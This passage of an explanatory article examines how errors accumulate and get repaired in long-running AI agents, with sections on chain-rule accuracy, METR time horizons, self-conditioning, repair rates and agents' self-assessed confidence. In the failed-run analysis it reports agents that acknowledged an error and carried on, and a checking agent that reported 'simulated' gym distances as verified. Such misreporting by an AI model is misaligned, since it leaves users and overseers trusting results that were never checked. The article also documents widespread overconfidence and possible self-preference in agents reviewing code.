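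None of these results contradicts the chain rule. They show that accuracy on an isolated question can be a poor estimate of accuracy on the same question within a chain. The surrounding text can matter even when it has no bearing on the answer. Liu and colleagues gave four DeepSeek models pairs of unrelated maths problems. The models solved the second problem in 36.2% of pairs when the prompt left out the first problem and in 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer. (They had several attempts, and the instructions differed too, so the answer itself may not explain the whole increase.)

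Multiplying the accuracies of individual steps can overestimate the whole chain's accuracy if those figures come from isolated tests, but tends to underestimate it if they are averages from real runs.

### How far average accuracies can be off

Average accuracies are easier to estimate than hazards because every run provides data for an average, while only runs without an earlier mistake can be used to estimate a hazard. If each step has a 10% hazard, 1,000 runs leave about 122 without a mistake after 20 steps and about five after 50. An engineer may therefore have only the averages, and needs to know how far their product could be from the true probability that a run finishes without a mistake.

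Proposition 2 of Lin and colleagues answers this. For each step, let p be its average accuracy and q its accuracy in runs with no earlier mistake, which is one minus the hazard. The first step has no earlier steps, so q₁ = p₁. Replacing p with q one step at a time splits the total error into separate contributions. For three steps,

q₁q₂q₃ − p₁p₂p₃ = q₁(q₂ − p₂)p₃ + q₁q₂(q₃ − p₃)

The left side is the actual chance that every step succeeds minus the product of the averages. On the right, each gap between q and p is multiplied only by probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the total error can't be larger than the sum of the gaps.

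Each gap also has an exact formula:

q − p = ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R) ÷ R)

Here R is the chance that every earlier step succeeded, and ρ is the correlation between that and success at this step. Lin and colleagues call ρ "prefix coupling". In the count of 1,000 refunds, ρ is 0.2, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.333 = 0.02, the difference between 92% and 90%.

The last factor in the formula grows as runs without mistakes become rarer. It is one third when R is 90%, 1 when R is 50% and 3 when R is 10%. The same correlation therefore produces a larger gap late in a long chain. The limit on the total error also becomes useless at that point, because it passes 1 and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. In an example with 20 steps and a 10% hazard at each, this happens once the correlations reach about 0.13.

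In a chain of any length, if the correlation ρ is positive at every step, each q is higher than its p, so the product of the average accuracies underestimates the share of runs that succeed.

### What counts as a correct step

Both propositions assume that no failure is repaired, so a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do. If an agent can recover from a failed step, even the exact chain rule gives only the chance of a run without mistakes, which can be well below the chance of a correct refund.

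Calibration also depends on how a correct step is defined. The coin examples use local labels, which mark a step as correct if it met its own goal. In the second version, heads lets step 1 meet its goal but makes step 2 fail. If a step counts as correct only when the run can still succeed after it, step 1 is never correct in that version, so 50% confidence in it is no longer calibrated.

Under the stricter labels, the product of calibrated confidences can't overstate a run's success on average, but it can still understate it. The stricter labels therefore remove only part of the mismatch between steps and runs, although Lin and colleagues conclude that local labels cause the mismatch and that the stricter ones remove it. A product of probabilities can't be higher than its last factor. The last step is correct exactly when the run succeeds, so a calibrated confidence in that step averages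 out to the run's success rate, and the product can't average more than that. The product can still be too low, as in the first version of the coin example, where both steps are still correct on heads and wrong on tails. The product there is still 25%, although the run succeeds half the time.

The stricter labels also require knowing whether a run can still succeed, which is what the agent is trying to estimate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent state, at each step, the probability that the whole run will succeed, instead of labelling individual steps. It argues that local correctness is "ill-defined" when many routes lead to a solution. Predicting the whole run's success removes the need to multiply step probabilities, but the agent has to judge the rest of the run in a single estimate.

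### Chains of unrelated questions

To measure how much of the error comes from confidence and how much from dependence between steps, Lin and colleagues built chains whose steps were unlikely to affect one another. Each chain had four separate questions, either school-level maths problems from GSM8K or trivia from TriviaQA. An open model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered the four questions either in one shared conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each of the four conditions. A run succeeded if all four answers were right.

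The table adds columns for the average product of the model's confidences and the product of its step accuracies, both calculated from the published averages.

| | Step accuracy | Step ECE | Product of confidences | Product of accuracies | Actual run success | Run ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, shared | 0.78 | 0.175 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.420 |
| Maths, separate | 0.79 | 0.184 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.528 |
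| Trivia, shared | 0.74 | 0.159 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.361 |
| Trivia, separate | 0.73 | 0.203 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.466 |

Multiplying the model's overconfident estimates for four steps turned calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per step into errors of 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole run. Multiplying the steps' actual accuracies instead gave a result within about one percentage point of the real success rate in three conditions, so the multiplication itself worked well.

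In the fourth, maths questions in a shared conversation, the product of accuracies was five points too low. This was also the only condition in which errors were measurably correlated, with an average correlation of 0.089 between pairs of steps. The overestimate there separates into two parts:

overestimate = (product of confidences − product of accuracies) − (actual success − product of accuracies)

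0.420 = 0.468 − 0.048

The step confidences and the dependence between steps both affect the overestimate. Dependence reduced it, and its effect was about a tenth as large as that of the step confidences. So if the steps are positively dependent and the product rule still gives a run confidence far above the real success rate, the step confidences must be the cause.

Overconfidence is usually the cause, but it may not be the whole explanation, because confidences that rise and fall together also raise their average product. The agent that stated 99% on clear emails and 81% on vague ones was perfectly calibrated, yet its average product over four steps was 69.6%, compared with 65.6% for the product of its average accuracies. This effect was negligible in the maths chains, where the model's average step confidence works out at about 0.957, and 0.957⁴ is already 0.84.

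A simple correction confirms that the confidences were at fault. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts run success from the mean, minimum, maximum, product and number of the step confidences, with no information about dependence. On held-out chains, it cut the run ECE to between 0.04 and 0.18.

The evidence for dependence in this experiment is weak. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.023 to 0.159, but the experiment tested four conditions, so one such result could be due to chance. No question used an earlier answer and no tool returned a result for later use, so the experiment also excluded most of the ways one step affects another in a real agent.

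### Errors in a simulated household

In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent carries out tasks through a series of actions and observes the result of each. Lin and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempt 134 games about four times each, for 512 runs of up to 50 steps. The simulator includes a planner that can calculate how many actions remain to finish the task from any position. The researchers counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that number.

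At step 20, the product of average step accuracies was 0.490, but the actual chance of making no wrong step was 0.622. At step 50, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. The product was too low at every length beyond the first few steps, as expected from Proposition 2 when dependence is positive. The gap at step 20 comes from a small difference in average accuracy per step, which is about 96.5% for the product and 97.7% for the actual figure. The proposition's limit on the error was 0.233 at step 20, where the actual error was 0.132, but the limit had grown to 0.757 by step 50 and was of little use.

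Some of this dependence arose because certain games were harder than others. The correlation between a correct step and an error-free run so far was 0.079 across all runs, but fell to 0.035 when the researchers removed that effect by comparing only repeated attempts at the same game. The remaining correlation suggests that mistakes themselves made later mistakes more likely. The within-game correlations for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers tested on the same games, also depend heavily on what counts as a correct step.

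| A step is correct if it … | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't move away from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| is an action the simulator allows | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| moves closer to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

Under the most lenient definition, 96% of Llama's steps were correct, which leaves too few failures to measure dependence well. The other two definitions give clearly positive correlations for both models. This evidence is better than that from the question chains, but it comes from two small models in one simulator. The models' step confidences were too low on average, whereas those in the question chains were too high.

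A run in this simulation can fail without containing an error. Of Qwen's 512 runs, 311 contained no step that moved away from the goal, but the published rates imply that about 68 of those runs failed. An agent that wanders around the house without getting closer to its goal makes no wrong step under the lenient definition, but it still runs out of time. The figure of 0.274 at step 50 appears to cover only runs that lasted that long, most of which were failures of this kind or worse. About 20 other runs succeeded despite a wrong step. A prediction based on perfect knowledge of every hazard would have put the success rate at 61%, but the agent completed 51% of its tasks.

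## How errors build up and get repaired in long runs

If every step in a chain has the same chance of failing and the system can never recover, its chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied this reasoning to language models in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far.) If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

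(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that an output of n tokens contains no errors is (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but there is dispute over the formula's assumptions that all tokens are equally likely to be wrong, that their errors are independent, and that no error is corrected later.

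Even if all of that were true, the formula would set no fixed limit on how long a chain can be. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve it for the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of success. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain that would look trivial on a single-step test, increases the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing from 69 to 693.

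### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has the best-known data on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures, and that the agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

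*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a simpler curve fitted the same data about as well. Under this curve, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. The time horizon is then a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

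A constant failure rate also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 32% of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the figure was 25% (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered within the noise. Across METR's models it was roughly 20%.

Human results did not fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant rate predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that the human data pooled people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

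In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses another researcher's analysis of METR's data using a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k, to the constant-rate model. With h as the 50% horizon, it can be written as

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

A k of 1 means the failure rate is constant, and a k below 1 means it falls as tasks get longer. Every model had a k significantly below 1, with most near 0.6. People had a k of about 0.37, which gives 22% at 12 hours, matching the human data. The table shows what the change means for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

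| Required success rate | Longest task, constant rate | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 25% | 20 hours | 32 hours |

The agent does better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and worse on short ones. A company that needed 99% reliability and relied on the constant rate would be badly overconfident about short tasks. But the Weibull figure is uncertain, because METR's logistic curve fits slightly better and, as Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. He concludes that nobody knows these high-reliability horizons well.

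METR's data can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as a run proceeds, because they record whether an agent completed tasks of different lengths, not when during a run it went wrong. Differences in difficulty between tasks could also make the failure rate appear to fall, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to the first figure would predict less than 4% for the second, so the rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each kind of task.

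*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, a horizon of 59 minutes would mean a 51% chance of failing in each hour of human work, and a horizon of 27 hours would mean a 2.5% chance. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but an error rate that falls this fast is a poor basis for predicting a permanent limit.

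METR's time horizons describe only tasks whose length affects how often models fail. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. On METR's original tasks, doubling the length multiplies those odds by about 1.8.

### A few hard steps

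One reply to LeCun is that most tokens carry little risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide an answer into k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical turning points, and n − k others that the surrounding text largely determines:

chance of a correct answer ≈ (1 − error rate on key tokens)ᵏ × (1 − error rate on other tokens)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If only 20 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are safe, the answer is correct 82% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, it would be correct only 0.004% of the time. The paper cites a measurement showing that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context.

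That measurement doesn't establish the paper's main conclusion. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, their number grows in proportion to the text, and the chance of success still falls exponentially, only more slowly. The decline stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does. They describe the model as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

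Hard steps can make a long run less likely to succeed. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy for two puzzles and asked for each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. OpenAI's o4-mini had a low error rate on every move in the Tower of Hanoi. In Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two blocks of pieces, it made almost no errors on most moves but failed a few more than half the time. Different models mostly had trouble with different moves.

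Checkers Jumping takes 195 moves with 13 pieces in each block. Suppose a model fails each of two moves half the time and never fails the others. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, so the product rule gives it a 37% chance of solving the puzzle, but the real chance is 25%. If it always failed one move and never failed the others, it would have the same average accuracy but never solve the puzzle. Differences in difficulty between the steps of one task therefore make the product of average accuracies too high, although differences between tasks make it too low, as with the clear and vague emails.

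Pushkin and Abbé found that when a model predicted each move in isolation, it had no way to recover from a mistake. Asking for the same move repeatedly and taking a vote didn't help when the model kept making the same mistake. Their method has the model predict eight moves at a time when its first answers disagree, and combines predictions that start from neighbouring positions. A wrong move can then lead to a visible contradiction a few moves later. With 13 pieces, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles this way and none when it predicted each move in isolation.

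### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

LeCun's formula also assumes that an error doesn't change the chance of later errors. Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from recordings, had already shown why this assumption can fail. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the total loss from such a system's mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length.

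Take a car that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. In situations like those in the recordings, it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and each mistake costs 1. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected cost over T steps would be εT. But once the car drifts towards the verge, it is somewhere the good driver never went, so the recordings contain no example of steering back. In the worst case it makes a mistake at every remaining step. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

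ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) ÷ 2

With ε at 1%, this limit is 0.55 for 10 steps and 2.1 for 20. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the cost.

The result concerns the total harm from mistakes. When one error leads to others, as when the refund agent finds the wrong order and keeps making mistakes, bad runs become worse and harder to rescue, but not more common.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy in 2011. They let the copy drive and had the expert label what it should have done in the situations it reached. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited loss, the copy's expected loss grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

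Language models have a similar mismatch. In pretraining they predict the next token of text that people wrote, but in use they continue their own text, including its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested whether those mistakes lead to further ones, using a task simple enough to rule out other explanations.

Researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on a task that needed no outside knowledge or planning. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99%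 per turn would have had about an even chance of completing 69.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

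Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Planting errors in the history reduced it further, and more errors led to a larger drop. Length affected larger models less. Three with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce a likely continuation will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

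Self-conditioning largely disappeared in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers. In the other models, removing the history reduced self-conditioning, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it.

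Reasoning also let models do far more within one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5, a 2025 model, could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which implies roughly one mistake in 10,000 additions. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could add 432.

The accuracy score at turn 100 counts an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that old mistakes no longer caused new ones in the reasoning models, but not that the models would find and fix an old one. An agent's history also contains tool results and plans that it can't simply ignore. If the refund agent has written down the wrong order number, reasoning carefully about the policy for that order won't help the customer.

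Evidence from real agents also suggests that one error makes another more likely, but it is less clear-cut. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding system, running on GPT-4. Its edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of this gap reflects difficulty, because hard programs produce more failed edits throughout a run. The paper also cites a study that compared runs with the same model and task. In that study, an unusual tool call was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call would also be unusual.

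### Decay faster than a constant rate

Khanal and colleagues expected correlated errors to speed up the decline in success, and they report that success in their data fell faster with task length than a constant error rate would predict. Their study is one of the largest of its kind, with 23,392 runs by ten open models on 396 tasks. The tasks cover software engineering, web research and document processing, and would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones.

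The paper forecasts performance on longer tasks by treating a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. Mistral Nemo on medium tasks and Qwen3 30B on long ones are its two examples of models that fell below this forecast. The table applies the same rule to all ten models.

| Model | Short | Medium, forecast | Medium, actual | Long, forecast | Long, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
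| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 65.3% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
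| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Six of the ten models fell below the forecast on medium tasks, one only barely, but eight beat it on long tasks. Many of the gaps are smaller than the margins of error, which reach ten percentage points. Success rates hardly changed between long and very long tasks, though a constant rate predicts another drop. Overall, the results don't show decay faster than a constant rate.

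The forecast also depends on how many steps a long task contains. If length is measured by the time a human would need, a long task is far more than four times as long as a short one, and the forecast would be so low that all ten models would score above it. If length is measured in tool calls, the difference between long and short tasks varies by field. Long document tasks needed only four to eight calls, hardly more than short ones, and partial-credit scores fell only slightly, from 0.74 on short tasks to 0.71 on long ones. In software engineering, long tasks took 15 to 25 calls, and scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

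Where success did fall below the forecast, correlation can't be the reason if a run needs every step to succeed, since at a fixed accuracy per step it raises the share of runs without a failure. The paper's appendix derives the opposite, an upper limit on success that gets lower as correlation rises:

chance that every step succeeds ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1) ÷ 2)

Here ε is the chance of failure at each step, T is the number of steps, and ρε² is the covariance between failures at any two steps. A two-step run disproves the formula. If each step fails 10% of the time and ρ is 1, the covariance is 0.01 and both steps succeed in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of runs, but the formula gives a maximum of 81.1%. The derivation is right that correlation makes the number of failures vary more between runs, but wrong that this makes failure-free runs rarer.

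A more likely explanation is that the steps themselves are harder in longer tasks. In the study, a short software task is to fix one faulty line, while a long one is to add a login system to several parts of a program. The paper's results fit this explanation: GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short tasks before completing the first subtask, but 25% of very long ones. An agent that fails at the first subtask has made few earlier mistakes that could have caused the failure, so the subtask was probably harder or the agent approached it differently. Khanal and colleagues instead interpret the increase as a sign of correlated errors. Each run also had a limit on steps and on the amount of text the model could read, and long tasks are more likely to hit those limits.

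The study also tested whether a notepad would help. The agent could save observations, and the software showed them to it on every turn. On the longer tasks, this made six models worse and made little difference to the other four. Khanal and colleagues attribute the decline to the extra calls and text. The notes could also have kept mistaken observations in view, but the study didn't test this.

### Where failed runs go wrong

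Success rates don't show when a run went wrong or whether the agent could have recovered. To find out, Wang and colleagues examined the full records of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure, when its effects became visible, and whether anything in the record contradicted it.

In the 88 runs where positions could be compared, the median error came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came after a further 67% of the run. The most common errors were bad decisions made with adequate information (42%), followed by invented facts or results (26%).

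In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had that evidence in its input and did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs one acknowledged the problem and continued anyway. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and agents retried or changed their plans in 34, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the agent would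 have repeated the error even after its state was restored.

These figures need heavy qualification because Claude, Anthropic's language model, did all the annotation, and the researchers did not measure how well it agreed with human annotators on the same questions. They did compare its choice of the original error with the step that human labellers had called decisive, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of 88 runs. Some disagreement is expected because the decisive step can come after the first error, but that does not explain the 11 runs in which Claude placed the error later than people did.

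The sample also contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any run in which an agent made a mistake, noticed it and went on to succeed. The finding that no repair worked is therefore weak evidence about how often repairs work in general. Some repairs succeeded even in these failed runs. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human labellers did, the agents had repaired the error the labellers chose and then failed because of another.

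Some failures in the collection had causes other than errors in reasoning. In 26 of one system's 58 runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

Some mistakes also have effects outside the agent that it can't undo by correcting its beliefs. Suppose the refund agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, the customer gets the money twice. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a 2026 test in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

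### Why the recovery rate matters so much

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how errors and repairs combine. At each step a run is clean, contaminated or failed. A contaminated run carries a mistake, such as the wrong order number, but can still be saved. A failed run can't. The run moves between these states with three probabilities:

- q, that a clean run becomes contaminated
- r, that a contaminated run becomes clean again
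- b, that a contaminated run fails for good

In LeCun's argument, a run fails at its first mistake. Here, a mistake can be repaired before the run fails, and the probability of this is r ÷ (r + b). The table gives the results after 100 steps, with b fixed at 5%.

| Error rate q | Repair rate r | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 0 | 31% | 22% |
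| 3% | 5% | 31% | 23% |
| 3% | 25% | 64% | 58% |
| 6% | 25% | 43% | 36% |

Adding a 5% repair rate improves survival as much as halving the error rate. With a repair rate of 25%, the agent repairs five out of six mistakes before they become fatal, and 64% of runs survive. Without any repair, the error rate would have to fall from 3% to below 0.6% to match that. An agent with a 6% error rate that repairs most of its mistakes does better than one with a 1.5% error rate that repairs none.

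Even with repair, the share of runs that survive declines exponentially in the long run, because each step carries some risk of a mistake that the agent won't repair in time. But the half-life, the number of steps after which half of runs have failed, rises from about 23 without repair to 150 with a repair rate of 25%. Agents can therefore complete very long tasks while making mistakes regularly, and success rates that fit a constant error rate can come from agents that recover from some of their mistakes.

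The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and the model assumes they stay the same throughout a run. That assumption would fail if self-conditioning made a contaminated agent less able to notice its mistake the longer the run continued. The repair rate also depends on how visible the mistake is. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers planted faults in agents' tool results. The agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. The refund agent would probably react to an error message from the shop's database, but the order for the wrong kettle looks like any other order.

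## How well agents judge their own runs

An agent can repair a mistake or stop a run that is going to fail only if it notices that something is wrong. When a mistake is as plausible as the wrong kettle order, the agent would have to doubt its own work to notice it. Researchers test for this doubt by asking agents before, during and after the work how likely the whole run is to succeed. This estimate is called run confidence.

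### Before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models from around the end of 2025 a random sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. These are real software problems that take 107 lines of changes across four files on average. A second agent, built on the same model, could read files but not run the tests, and it estimated the chance that the first would succeed. It saw the task and the existing code before the work, the run so far during the work, and the finished patch (the set of code changes) afterwards.

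| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

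Estimates made after the work were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. They were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. For all three models, every method in the paper's main comparison had a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always stating 50%.

Estimates made before the work had slightly higher AUROCs (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), although the estimating agent had less information. With 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The estimate before the work was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not find the exact name of the setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

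During the work, confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but the drop was a poor warning of failure because it also happened in successful runs. Average confidence in successes and failures stayed within about five points of each other, and Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last of these checks, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, stayed at 0.53. Its estimates had only moved closer to a low success rate, which a team watching ECE alone would have mistaken for the agent learning how the run was going. Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it had only 22 successes.

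### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate cut expected calibration error for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that added a missing field an 85% chance of success, but the fix failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had found that another function would still leave the field out of the output, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

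For GPT, though, the new prompt lowered estimates by nearly the same amount whether patches worked (11 points) or not (12 points). Platt scaling, the recalibration method described earlier, reduced the ordinary reviewer's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the new prompt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the reviewer's estimates barely distinguished working patches from failing ones, and a curve that turned nearly every estimate into 35% could also produce a tiny ECE.

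For the other two models, the bug-hunting prompt may have added information about which patches fail, which recalibration can't do. It lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 on failing patches and 8 on working ones. The gap between failing and working patches isn't statistically significant for either model. Bug-hunting also cost 52 cents per patch instead of 23.

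A model might also favour its own work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, which Kaddour and colleagues interpret as self-preference. But Gemini was also more confident in GPT's patches than in its own, at 91% against 72%. GPT's patches passed more often in the main experiment, so both reviewers may simply have recognised better work, although both were still far too confident.

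### Asking after every tool call

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), ten OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a relatively easy set of software problems, and estimated their chance of success after each tool call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less so. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better at judging their chances than the others.

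The Sonnet models' discrimination rose early in the run and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they later solved and more slowly on tasks they later failed.

Claude's confidence rose during the work in one study and collapsed in the other. The studies used different models, tasks and questions. Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer, whose prompt told it to consider "signs of confusion", while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. Whether confidence rises or falls during a run may depend as much on the prompt as on the run.

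In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine small programming contracts. A model earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure, and could decline any contract. It could complete half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Each model could see the results of its earlier contracts. GPT-4.1 barely lowered its confidence after repeated failures and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete.

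All the models acted roughly rationally given the probabilities they stated, so bad probabilities mainly caused the bad decisions. The contracts had equal gains and losses, which put the cut-off at 50%, and they didn't test whether models would respect a cut-off of 90% or 99%. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the finding of Wang, Zhou and colleagues that models ignore the penalty for a wrong answer.

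### Calibration at each point in a run

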